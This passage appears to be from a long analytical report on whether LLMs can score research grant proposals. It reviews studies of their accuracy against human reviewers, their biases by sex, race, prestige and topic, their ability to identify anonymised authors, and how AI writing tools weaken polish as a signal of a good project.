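The UKRI study has the most data on how good such scores are. It covered four competitions from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. The best of the six LLMs was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. Its scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores. Individual reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 with each other.

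Both 0.19 and 0.24 are low partly because the reviewer at the other end of the comparison is noisy. A funder would rather know how closely each judge tracks merit. In the noise model, the LLM's correlation with a reviewer is the LLM's correlation with merit multiplied by the reviewer's, which is the square root of the reliability. Using the study's unrounded figures,

LLM's correlation with merit = 0.186 / √0.242 = 0.38

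One reviewer's correlation with merit = √0.242 = 0.49

The reviewers' average score offers a rough check. If each proposal had three reviewers, their average would correlate with merit at 0.70, and dividing 0.263 by 0.70 gives 0.38 again.

In the imagined competition with 500 proposals and 100 grants, assuming bell curves, a funder who relied on this LLM alone would pick about 37 of the 100 best proposals. One reviewer would pick 43, three would pick 56, and a random draw would pick 20.

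The same model can be used to estimate how much the LLM would add alongside human reviewers. A judge whose scores have a correlation of *c* with merit adds information equal to *c*²/(1 − *c*²). This is 0.32 for one reviewer and 0.17 for the LLM, so the LLM adds about half as much as a reviewer. If the judges' errors are unrelated and *S* is the sum of these amounts, the best weighted average of their scores has a correlation of √(*S*/(1 + *S*)) with merit.

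| Who scores the proposal | Correlation with merit |
|---|---|
| LLM alone | 0.38 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and the LLM | 0.67 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and the LLM | 0.73 |
| Four reviewers | 0.75 |

On these numbers, a funder who can find only two reviewers would gain a fair amount of accuracy by adding the LLM, but replacing a willing third reviewer with the LLM would reduce accuracy slightly.

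These calculations assume that all reviewers are equally reliable, and the formulas are exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for the rank correlations in the study. A more serious problem is that the noise model counts reviewers' shared mistakes as merit, and this inflates the 0.38 if the LLM overrates fluent writing as they do. However, Thelwall and colleagues could not give the LLM the sections on the team, costs, data and ethics, which the reviewers' criteria covered, so it might do better with the full application.

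The LLM was probably about equally good at scoring social science and engineering proposals. Its correlations with single reviewers were lower in the two social science competitions (0.17 and 0.18) than in the two engineering competitions (both 0.20), but this is probably because the social science reviewers were noisier. They agreed less with each other, and when the correction is applied to each competition separately, all four figures are between 0.36 and 0.40. In the social science competition where reviewers agreed least, a single reviewer's corrected figure was 0.44, not far above the LLM's 0.39.

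The LLM did worse when compared with panel members. Its scores correlated at 0.14 with those of single panellists, whose scores correlated at 0.38 with each other's. This comparison is unfair to the LLM because panellists had read the same three reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which makes them agree more. Panellists also scored only shortlisted proposals, which differ less in merit. Even so, these results are no reason to let an LLM of this kind decide which proposals near the funding line get funded, and Thelwall and colleagues consider the correlations too weak to justify replacing experts at the panel stage.

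### Other tests against human decisions

Sandström and Thelwall's Swedish study of 142 medical fellowship proposals from 1994 found a slightly higher correlation, 0.33, for the same Gemma model when it read only titles and summaries. The benchmark was also higher. Where two expert panels had scored the same proposal, their scores correlated at 0.62, but this rests on 26 proposals and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81. Thelwall and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues' correlations between AI and expert rankings at the neutron source ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool. Those proposals were short requests to use one facility, which may be easier to compare than research plans from across a whole discipline.

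Varapaev and colleagues compared SAGE's scores for 35 applications with the three original reviews of each, and found a correlation of 0.41, with an uncertainty range of 0.19 to 0.60. In a second round, the foundation's reviewers read SAGE's draft reviews and then scored the applications again, criterion by criterion. The correlation rose to 0.61, but this is weak evidence of SAGE's accuracy, because people who have just read a draft review tend to move towards its scores. SAGE also beat a simpler method that used one prompt per criterion, but that comparison has the same problem, because the reviewers had seen only SAGE's drafts.

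Stanford Impact Labs tested its AI tournament on more than 200 applications from four years, using its own funding decisions as the benchmark. The tournament was as good as the generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals that eventually won. The generalists had an advantage because they had drawn up the shortlists, and a proposal they dropped could not win. The AI may also have had an advantage, because an agent researching the background of an old proposal could find an announcement that the project had won. The published account gives no accuracy figures and names no models, so outsiders cannot tell how much either advantage mattered.

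The system's trial in a live competition was better protected against that risk. Staff ran the 2025-26 competition as usual and showed the AI reports to the decision-makers just before they settled the shortlist. The reports helped in ways that did not depend on the AI's ranking being right. They included points about borderline proposals that the human reviewers had missed, and later helped staff choose expert reviewers and interview questions.

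### Flaws the models miss

A correlation with reviewers' scores doesn't show what an LLM has detected in the proposals. To find out, Thorne and colleagues planted 42 kinds of flaw, one at a time, in the six real proposals. The flaws included an inflated budget, an impossible timetable and a missing key team member. Three other LLMs then decided by majority whether each review had criticised the flaw or an obvious consequence of it. Two of the three agreed with a human on every case in a sample of 50.

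The reviews caught only 21 per cent of the planted flaws. Section-by-section review did best, with a detection score of 0.29, compared with 0.17 for both the single pass and the council. The results also varied a great deal by type of flaw:

- Fit with the call: about 41 per cent caught. In these cases Thorne and colleagues had altered the text of the call rather than the proposal, and the LLM may have noticed because funding calls are public and it had seen many like them in training.
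- Budget: about 29 per cent.
- Timetable: about 21 per cent.
- The team's ability to deliver: about 8 per cent.
- Clarity: about 1 per cent in a single pass and 15 per cent section by section. No arrangement ever objected to undefined acronyms.

The clarity result is probably because LLMs can usually work out from context what an undefined acronym means, even when it would stop a human reviewer. This tolerance for poor explanations might help a good project with a bad write-up, but an LLM may also fill in a missing step in the argument and give the applicant credit for it.

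The missed changes to the team and the budget are harder to excuse, because a proposal that has lost its only statistician is less likely to succeed. However, the test has no human benchmark, and tired reviewers might also miss many of the planted flaws. The test also covers only one small model and six proposals from a single department.

Human assessors judged most of the LLM's comments valid, but they agreed less with its criticisms than with its praise. The comments leaned towards compliance issues such as data protection, while experienced reviewers tended to ask whether the project as a whole deserved public money.

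The other LLMs in the Swedish study, like the main one, did no better with the full proposal than with the title and summary. Nobody can check a research method from a title, and Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores were guesses from patterns rather than evaluations in any meaningful sense. The LLMs may simply have recognised the topics and kinds of approach that experts tend to like. That can be good enough for a rough ranking, but it doesn't help to spot a proposal with an appealing summary but a method that cannot work.

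### Where to draw the line in triage

Triage requires less accuracy from a model than choosing winners does. Suppose the funder in the imagined competition rejects the 100 proposals ranked lowest by an LLM as accurate as Gemma. It would reject about seven of the 100 best proposals, compared with about four if it used one human reviewer's ranking and 20 if it chose at random. Whether seven is acceptable depends on whether people check the rejects, as at la Caixa. They may rescue several of the seven, although quick readers make mistakes too.

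The Indian study by Nagarajappa and colleagues shows how much depends on the cut-off. Its LLM read only each proposal's objectives and answered yes or no to whether they fitted the programme's themes. The developers also added fixed rules that rejected any proposal containing certain phrases.

The LLM method was far too strict. It rejected 715 of the 959 proposals, including 175 that the committee had selected, while the committee itself had rejected 636. Rejecting 715 at random would have lost about 241 of the committee's choices, so the LLM had some skill, but the strict cut-off made that skill of little use. If a model gives a score or a probability instead of a plain yes or no, the funder can move the cut-off after seeing the errors.

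Requiring two different methods to agree also helps. The LLM and the study's keyword method both rejected the same 495 proposals. If the funder had rejected only those, it would have lost at most 68 of the proposals the committee chose, because the keyword method rejected only 68 of them, and possibly far fewer. It would still have cut the number of proposals by half. Methods that work in different ways are less likely to make the same mistakes than three similar models trained on the same scores.

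### What larger models might change

The LLMs in most of these studies are far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers used small models because the proposals had to stay offline, and Thorne and colleagues had only one graphics processor per machine. Funders who insist on similar conditions will keep using weaker models than the best available, although downloadable models are improving too.

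The old results are most useful as a minimum, since later models are unlikely to do worse. They also let us define a good result in advance. A model would equal one UKRI reviewer if its scores correlated at 0.24 with single reviewers' scores, and would equal the average of three reviewers at about 0.34. Even a perfect judge of merit would reach only 0.49, so a correlation of 0.35, though it looks low, would be an excellent result on these data.

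It is hard to predict from the existing studies how much better a larger model would do. The smallest version of Gemma did clearly worse than the largest. But two models designed to reason step by step did worse on the UKRI proposals than the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B, although their scores were averaged over half as many runs. In the Swedish study, a model more than twice Gemma's size scored 0.23 on titles and summaries, compared with Gemma's 0.33. All of these models are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about models many times larger.

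Some of the weaknesses look temporary. Reviewing section by section probably helped because small models handle long documents badly, and a stronger model may not need it. The tendency to overlook unclear writing could last longer. A more capable LLM will be even better at inferring what an undefined term means, so it may flag the term only if the prompt tells it to look for unclear writing.

### Imitating reviewers and forecasting results

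The systems at la Caixa and UKRI are both meant to reproduce a judgement that people make before a project begins. When reviewers' scores are the standard, an AI that disagrees with all the reviewers counts as wrong, even if the project later shows it was right. An AI could instead forecast outcomes, such as whether a clinical trial will recruit enough patients or an instrument will work within three years. Checking those forecasts against what happens can show whether the AI or the reviewers were more accurate.

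There is little evidence on real projects. Thelwall and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Sikimić and Radovanović in which older machine-learning methods predicted several measures of project outcomes well at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory. The study did not compare the predictions with expert scores, so it cannot show whether they contained any information that reviewers lacked.

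A fair contest between an AI and reviewers would start with questions that have clear answers and a deadline. Both sides would give a probability for each project. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the project succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. If 30 per cent of projects usually succeed, forecasting 0.3 every time will give an average score of 0.21. An AI or a reviewer who cannot beat 0.21 has told the funder nothing more useful than the success rate it already knew.

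Testing whether an LLM can predict how research projects turn out requires projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended, or new projects whose results may take several years. With older projects, the LLM may have read the resulting papers and be recalling the results rather than predicting them. Skill at forecasting elections or inflation might not carry over to research, because those forecasts can draw on polls, prices and long records of similar events, whereas a research project may be the first of its kind.

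The choice of question also matters, because a funder that asked only whether a project would produce a paper would learn to favour safe projects. It would need to ask about large successes too, but these are rare, so it might need several hundred projects to see a clear difference between forecasters. It would also need results from some projects that the AI or the reviewers had ranked low.

La Caixa already has one such project, the 2022 winner that its models and both checkers would have rejected. The programme's grants run for three years, so the results should be available by now. One case is limited evidence, but any funder could collect more by recording the AI's forecast beside the reviewers' scores for each new grant.

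## Which applicants are favoured

Adding reviewers reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of bias. If most reviewers mark applicants from small universities half a point too low, the average of 13 reviewers will also be about half a point too low.

Bias here means giving different scores to applicants of equal merit because of who they are, where they work or what they have won before. Nobody knows the correct scores, so some researchers compare real applicants with similar records, although these applicants may differ in ways the records don't show. Others avoid this problem by sending out identical documents under different names, but these studies usually take place outside real competitions.

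### Women and men

The best-known study is Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold's *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997). They obtained the scores of 114 applicants for Swedish medical fellowships, from the same competition that *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* later used to test LLMs. They measured each applicant's output by adding up the impact factors of the journals that had published it (the average number of citations each journal's recent papers receive). Among equally productive applicants, women's competence scores were about 0.2 points lower than men's on a scale from 0 to 4. A woman needed roughly three extra papers in Nature or Science to make up the difference. A connection to a committee member raised an applicant's score by about as much as being a man did, even though that member took no part in the scoring.

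Later studies mostly found smaller gaps or none. Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on a later Swedish round in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008). Women's scores were 10 per cent higher than comparable men's, but applicants with a connection to a reviewer still had a 15 per cent advantage. A 2009 meta-analysis by Herbert Marsh and colleagues found no sex difference for grant proposals across countries and disciplines, but a gap in men's favour for fellowships.

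Fellowship reviewers put more weight on the person, which may explain why the gap persists there. Holly Witteman and colleagues (2019) tested this in Canada, where the national health research funder had split its grants into two programmes, one in which reviewers judged mainly the proposed science and one in which they judged mainly the scientist. They analysed 23,918 applications, of which about 16 per cent succeeded. After adjustment for age and field, women's chance of success was 4 percentage points lower than men's when reviewers focused on the scientist. When reviewers focused on the science, it was 0.9 points lower, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reviewers may have undervalued women's records, or the records may have differed in ways that age and field did not capture.

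### Black applicants to the NIH

Donna Ginther and colleagues (2011), in *Race, Ethnicity, and NIH Research Awards*, examined about 83,000 applications from 2000 to 2006. Black applicants were 13 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win funding. The gap was still 10 points after the researchers accounted for education, training, employer, earlier awards and publications. In 2018, Ginther and colleagues used more detailed publication records from the CVs in a smaller sample, which explained a substantial part of the gap but not all.

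Part of the remaining gap comes from what people propose to study. Travis Hoppe and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists*, found that Black applicants more often proposed research on communities and populations, which had lower success rates than research on biological mechanisms. Topic choice accounted for over 20 per cent of the gap. A 2021 reanalysis by Michael Lauer and colleagues found that reviewers scored these topics about as well as others, but the applications mostly went to NIH institutes that funded a smaller share of what they received.

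In the most direct test of how reviewers react to race, Forscher and colleagues had 412 reviewers score NIH proposals on which the applicants' names had been replaced with names that suggested white or Black men or women. The names made almost no difference to the scores. This suggests that records, topics and institute budgets explain more of the NIH gap than reviewers' reactions to names do. But the experiment covered only individual scoring of fairly strong proposals, and bias could still enter when a panel meets.

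### Famous names and earlier winners

Fame can have a much larger effect. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, describe an experiment in which Huber and colleagues invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the junior author's.

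Winning a grant also makes the next one more likely. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared young Dutch researchers who scored just above a funding line with those who scored just below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding, a difference of about €180,000, partly because the narrow losers applied less often. The effects of a small bias or of luck near the funding line can therefore grow over a career.

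The extra money does not necessarily mean that the winners were better scientists. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) similarly compared narrow winners and narrow losers among junior NIH applicants. More of the losers dropped out of the NIH system, but those who stayed produced more highly cited work than the winners did. The dropouts may have been weaker researchers, but Wang, Jones and Wang concluded that this alone did not explain the difference.

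### How bias gets into an AI allocator

A model trained on past decisions can pick up prejudices that reviewers shared, and deleting names from the training data doesn't fully prevent this. If reviewers marked down applicants whose first language was not English, the model can learn to mark down their style of writing.

La Caixa left personal and institutional details out of its training data. Before the trial, the foundation checked its past reviews and found no evidence of systematic bias by characteristics such as sex or geography. The people who checked the flagged proposals still worried that the models might discriminate by sex or mother tongue. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend checking whether women lead a disproportionate share of the flagged proposals. The check would take little effort and is worth doing, although a difference could have causes other than bias.

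An LLM that has never seen a funding decision can still be biased, because its general training text often associates certain people and places with success. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small OpenAI model invent 8,000 academic CVs, each from a name, a field and a university. The model gave tenure to 55 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women, while the actual figures for full-time American faculty were 54 and 41 per cent. It also gave tenure far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford than to people at two little-known public universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

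But these associations don't always affect scores. When the researchers had another small model, GPT-4o mini, review papers under the same names, differences by sex and race were at most 0.3 per cent of the average score.

### Same text, different name

Howell and colleagues took ten published papers and paired each with every combination of 40 invented names and the same four universities. They asked the model five separate questions and repeated the runs, collecting 402,500 responses. The little-known universities lowered quality scores by about 1 per cent when the model acted as an editor and 0.6 per cent when it acted as a reviewer. They also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent. These were good papers, though, and a small penalty could matter more for work near the cutoff for acceptance.

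In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine LLMs on 252 machine-learning papers, changing one detail about the author at a time. All nine favoured authors from highly ranked universities. They also gave higher ratings to senior researchers and to authors with long publication lists. The author's sex had a smaller effect, which favoured men in some models and women in others. In one review, a Gemini model wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

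Most of the paired ratings in that experiment were ties, but ties can hide a preference. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of giving a paper a 6 and a 40 per cent chance of a 7, and a better university changes those chances to 55 and 45 per cent. The most likely score is still 6, but the expected score rises from 6.40 to 6.45. Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated expected scores for several models. When one small model reviewed accepted papers, the higher-ranked university won 4 per cent of comparisons on whole-number ratings and 69 per cent on expected scores. A funder that breaks ties by averaging repeated runs, as in the UKRI study, will get close to the expected scores, so this preference would affect its ranking.

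Famous names had a larger effect in the economics experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, which used 330 papers and four models. GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a top male economist than when they were anonymous, and the standard deviation of its ratings across papers was 0.58. If a famous name gave a proposal the same advantage in a competition that funds one in five, an average applicant's chance would rise from 20 to about 43 per cent, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. Famous women gained less than famous men, and random names of either sex made no clear difference.

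All four models also gave higher ratings to papers from MIT and Harvard. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, gave lower ratings to papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa. The same model agreed best with reviewers on the UKRI proposals, so a model can agree well with reviewers overall and still be biased.

The direction of country bias can depend on the task. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), five LLMs played a professor with an article, a dataset or a CV to share. When requests came one at a time, every model granted all of them. When only one of two people could have the material, three large commercial models chose the person from the Global South 75 to 87 per cent of the time, mostly favouring poorer countries. Two small models did so 15 and 30 per cent of the time. The models had almost no other information about the people, so country would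 probably matter less between two full proposals. But a funder that ranks proposals in pairs should test the model on pairs, because scoring proposals one at a time may not reveal the same bias.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of prestige when two LLMs scored 165 machine-learning papers presented with no affiliation, a prestigious one or an invented obscure one. One model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and the other's were just as close. But the models also barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. When they saw only the text, with no affiliation, their average scores ranged only from 7.0 to 7.2 across groups of papers that human reviewers had scored from 3.4 to 6.8 on average. A model that gives nearly every paper a 7 will look fair in this kind of test even though it is useless for choosing winners.

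Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones. The experiments are more useful as a way for a funder to test whichever model it plans to use.

### Why an AI is easier to check

The best fairness argument for an AI allocator is that a funder can measure its bias and act to reduce it. *Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025), an opinion article on science funding, argues that developers can hide applicants' identities from an AI, audit its decisions and retrain it, whereas committees rarely correct their biases even when they know about them.

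A funder could test whether a model marks down a particular university by taking 500 old proposals, making two copies of each that differ only in the university's name, and having the model score every copy ten times. If a single score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap between two copies' scores varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. Averaging over 5,000 pairs of scores reduces the uncertainty to 0.71/√5,000, or 0.01 points. The funder could detect a penalty of 0.03 points, about a tenth of the spread in the best LLM's average scores in one UKRI engineering competition.

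Researchers can also test human reviewers with altered copies of a proposal, as Forscher and colleagues did. But a reviewer who sees the same proposal twice will notice, so the test needs hundreds of reviewers, and the result may not apply to next year's panel. A model can score each copy without access to the others, and the funder can use the model version that passes the test to score the real competition. If the supplier updates the model, the funder needs to run the test again.

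Once the funder finds a penalty, it can remove the detail that triggers it, adjust the scores or retrain the model. Telling the model to be fair is less dependable. Howell and colleagues cite evidence that such instructions often produce only superficial or unstable improvements, and they recommend strict blinding instead.

### What blinding leaves in place

Blinding has partly helped with human reviewers. In an experiment that Richard Nakamura and colleagues published in 2021, reviewers scored 1,200 NIH applications both in full and with identifying details removed. Removing the details roughly halved the gap between white and Black applicants' scores by lowering white applicants' scores, while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. White applicants may have lost an unearned advantage from their reputations, or they may have made their case better in the deleted parts of the application.

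Deleting a name is not always enough to hide a writer's identity from an LLM. GPT-4o mini identified who really wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers after the names were removed, and the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to stop it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), LLMs picked the right author of an anonymised scientific text 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for human researchers.

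Current models can identify a text's author without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 new papers on language research, and it named at least one author for 46 per cent of them. The models were much better at recognising people whose writing was familiar to them. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92 per cent of short stories and novel excerpts by writers it described as very familiar, but under 2 per cent of texts by people it described as unfamiliar.

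Blinding could therefore fail for famous applicants, whose names raised scores in the economics experiment, even if it works for unknown ones. A funder can test for this by asking the model to guess who wrote each blinded proposal. If it often guesses right, the funder cannot rely on blinding alone, although the model may not use the author's identity when scoring.

Proposals also contain clues to the applicant's identity that papers may not. An applicant may need to mention a particular telescope, patient registry or earlier experiment to show that the project is feasible. Deleting these details hides the applicant's identity but also weakens the case for the project.

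Topic is even harder to hide, because it is part of what the funder has to judge. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two LLMs score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work involving surveys, patients and students. The word "questionnaire" appeared in 5.3 per cent of the lower-scoring half of articles and 1.8 per cent of the higher-scoring half. These patterns could reflect real differences in quality. But the two models' scores also differed systematically by topic, with Gemma 3 27B giving relatively higher scores to work on machine learning, so at least one model must have been biased.

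An LLM's preferences for certain topics could disadvantage some groups of people even if applicants' names are hidden. Hoppe and colleagues found that Black NIH applicants more often chose to study communities, so an LLM that undervalues such research would tend to give them lower scores. Testing the LLM on the same proposal under different names would not reveal this, because the topic would not change.

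Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, had ChatGPT score 89,744 British journal articles from their titles and abstracts alone. Articles with male first authors scored slightly higher in most fields. Compared with a ranking based on expert scores, ChatGPT's ranking favoured men in 23 of 34 fields and women in 11. The difference was statistically significant in 13 fields, and favoured men in 11 of those. The gaps were generally small, and the expert scores were averages for whole departments, so the comparison is rough. Topic and method could plausibly explain the pattern, but the complexity of the abstracts did not. Men and women may also choose different words in blinded proposals.

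### Judging the project before the person

Blinding also hides the applicant's track record. This matters little for a finished paper, because reviewers can read the results. A proposal describes work that hasn't been done yet, and a team that has completed three similar clinical trials is more likely to complete a fourth. An LLM is biased if it gives an identical paper a higher score because the author has 100 earlier publications, but some of that increase may be justified for a proposal.

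Thelwall and colleagues could not measure how much the team section matters, because they had no team sections to give their LLMs. A funder with complete applications could run an LLM with and without that section, then check whether including it improved the LLM's forecasts of which projects would finish or mainly moved famous applicants up the ranking.

A sensible compromise is to score the project blind, then reveal the team and ask only whether it can do the work. A famous laboratory would pass this check but gain no extra points for its fame. The Canadian results support judging the project before revealing the team, since the gap between men and women was largest when reviewers focused on the scientist. The funder would be somewhat less able to tell a good team from an outstanding one, which could matter a lot for a difficult clinical trial but probably little for a modest desk study.

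Even at the second step, the funder should be wary of counting earlier grants as evidence of ability. Two of the young Dutch researchers could have received almost identical scores but have very different lists of grants eight years later. Publications, data and completed projects are better evidence, although they too depend partly on funding.

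## When good writing is mistaken for a good project

Reviewers still see the writing when an applicant's name is hidden. They have long taken a clear, well-organised proposal as a sign of a good project. They had some reason to, because explaining a research plan clearly took time and an understanding of the problem. Applicants can now get much of that clarity from AI writing tools without spending the time or understanding the problem.

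Adrian Barnett, a statistician who worked on the Australian study of panel scores, tried this in 2026 and described the result in Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*. He gave an AI tool the funder's criteria, a guide to good applications, and the title and aim of one of his own failed proposals. After two hours and about twenty further prompts, he had a nearly finished application. He had put little thought into it but believed it could win funding with a bit more polishing.

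### Why polish used to carry information

Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, an action can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have the quality than for people who lack it.

Suppose winning a grant is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant, and a funder funds every polished proposal. Polishing takes 4 units for an applicant with a strong project and 14 for one with a weak project, because making a confused plan look clear is hard work. The applicant with the strong project gains 6 by polishing, while the other would lose 4 and so doesn't do it. The funder can therefore find the strong projects just by looking for polish, even if polish is worthless in itself.

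Now an AI tool cuts the cost of writing a polished proposal to 1 for strong applicants and 2 for weak ones. Both gain by writing one, so both do, and the funder can no longer use polish to tell them apart. If there are 50 strong applicants, 50 weak ones and money for 50 grants, a funder with nothing else to go on will give about 25 grants to weak projects. Polishing is still worthwhile for everyone, because an even chance of a grant worth 10 is worth 5. The strong applicants' average gain falls from 6 to 4, while the weak applicants' rises from 0 to 3. The total cost of writing falls only from 200 to 150, because twice as many people now write polished proposals.

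Making polished writing easier to produce does not always destroy the signal. If the tool had cut the cost to 1 for strong applicants and 11 for weak ones, weak applicants would still have stayed away and strong ones would have saved 3 each. The signal fails when polish costs a weak applicant less than the grant is worth. Real proposals also contain things that polish cannot honestly supply, such as pilot data, so a judge usually has other evidence.

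### What happened when writing became cheap

The best field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where programmers bid for small jobs and attach a short written proposal to each bid. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 jobs posted between 2021 and 2024. It used an LLM to grade proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job.

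Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15, and among hired workers, tailoring no longer predicted a successful job. The time spent on the application still predicted success, but employers couldn't see it.

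In April 2023 the website introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and the ones that workers spent longest on tended to score lower. Proposal scores also varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, so a funder can't assume that a wide spread of scores means an AI allocator is still finding real differences.

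Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and then simulated removing written proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures don't measure what happened after 2022, because the simulation assumes that writing carries no information at all. Employers ended up about as well off as before because they paid lower wages. A research funder would not get these savings, since weak projects rarely cost less.

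Freelancers spent an average of a minute and a half on each application, so very little technology was enough to undermine the signal. Research proposals take far longer and contain more evidence. But *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, found a similar though smaller effect with job applications and pitches for start-ups. In the 2023 experiments, 343 people wrote pitches in one field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. People with hiring or investing experience then estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. ChatGPT made the pitches look slightly better and increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the measure. On the simplest measure, the average squared error, the change was too small to detect.

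The evaluators knew which writers had used ChatGPT and took this into account. On average, they gave writers a 45 per cent chance of being experts, with or without the tool, but its use made it harder for them to tell which writers were experts. It also made them willing to pay about 6 to 9 per cent more for a background check or some market research.

Scientific papers show the same loss of information. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed preprints, papers posted online before peer review. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among preprints written without LLMs, but with a lower chance among those with signs of LLM help. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. These are correlations, and software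 that detects LLM text makes mistakes, but the results suggest that impressive prose has become a poor guide to quality.

An AI allocator trained on old decisions could be slow to adjust when polished writing stops being evidence of a good project. A classifier trained on proposals written before 2023, when polish was such evidence, will keep rewarding polish until somebody retrains it. Retraining on newer scores helps only if the reviewers who gave them have started giving polish less weight.

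### The wording that human reviewers reward

Writing style affected people's judgements of research long before LLMs. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which language proficiency or writing style influenced human reviewers. The paper also describes a way to test LLM reviewers by rewriting papers in different styles.

Gates Foundation reviewers scored grant proposals without knowing who had written them. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray studied 6,794 of these proposals in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, according to FHI 360's *Do I write like a girl?*. Women were 16 per cent less likely than men to get a high score, Meredith Somers reports for MIT Sloan. Women more often used "narrow" words, which belong to particular topics, while men more often used "broad" words, which appear in proposals of many kinds. Reviewers scored proposals with broad words higher and those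 with narrow words lower. Once Kolev and colleagues took the text into account, the gap between women and men was no longer statistically significant.

The broad words that predicted high scores did not predict better results later. If they had, reviewers might have been right to prefer them as a sign of more ambitious projects. Among applicants who won, women's scientific output increased more than men's. This is one of the few cases where researchers could compare reviewers' taste in writing with what the projects went on to produce.

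Wording is also linked to the size of awards. David Markowitz (2019) analysed more than 19,000 abstracts of grants from the US National Science Foundation in *What Words Are Worth*. Larger awards were associated with longer abstracts, fewer common words and language that expressed more certainty. Each extra word was associated with about $372 more in funding. This is much weaker evidence of bias than the Gates study, because an expensive project has more parts to describe and the study included only funded projects.

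Qian and colleagues found that NIH proposals with more LLM-written text were more likely to be funded. This holds when they compare proposals by the same investigator, so it does not just reflect better scientists adopting LLMs sooner. But the writing may not have fooled reviewers. Funded projects with more LLM-written text also led to about 5 per cent more papers in their first year or two, although not to more highly cited ones. Investigators may have used LLMs more on projects that were already well advanced.

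### How LLM judges respond to style

Researchers test how style affects an LLM judge's decisions by changing a text's style without changing its substance. Most of these tests use short answers to questions, so they are more useful for identifying weaknesses to look for than for predicting how much those weaknesses would matter in a grant competition.

The length of an answer has a large effect on how an LLM judges it. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) had an LLM judge compare a model's standard answers with those it gave when told to be concise or verbose. The concise answers won 23 per cent of their comparisons and the verbose ones won 64 per cent, though longer answers may sometimes have been more helpful. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42 to 52 per cent, so the problem is fairly easy to reduce. Page limits on grant proposals also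 help.

A preference for confidence would do more harm in grant review, because a good applicant ought to admit what could go wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, found that LLM judges, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty, even when the content was correct. Barnett noticed that the AI's version of his application was confident and easy to read, whereas his original had got bogged down in "what ifs". A careful reviewer may have wanted to know about some of those.

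Citations can make a text seem authoritative even when they don't support it. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen et al., 2024) found that adding invented references to weak answers could change an LLM judge's verdict. An AI allocator that can look up each reference should be harder to fool this way. It would still need to check whether a real paper supports the claim, which takes more work than checking that the paper exists.

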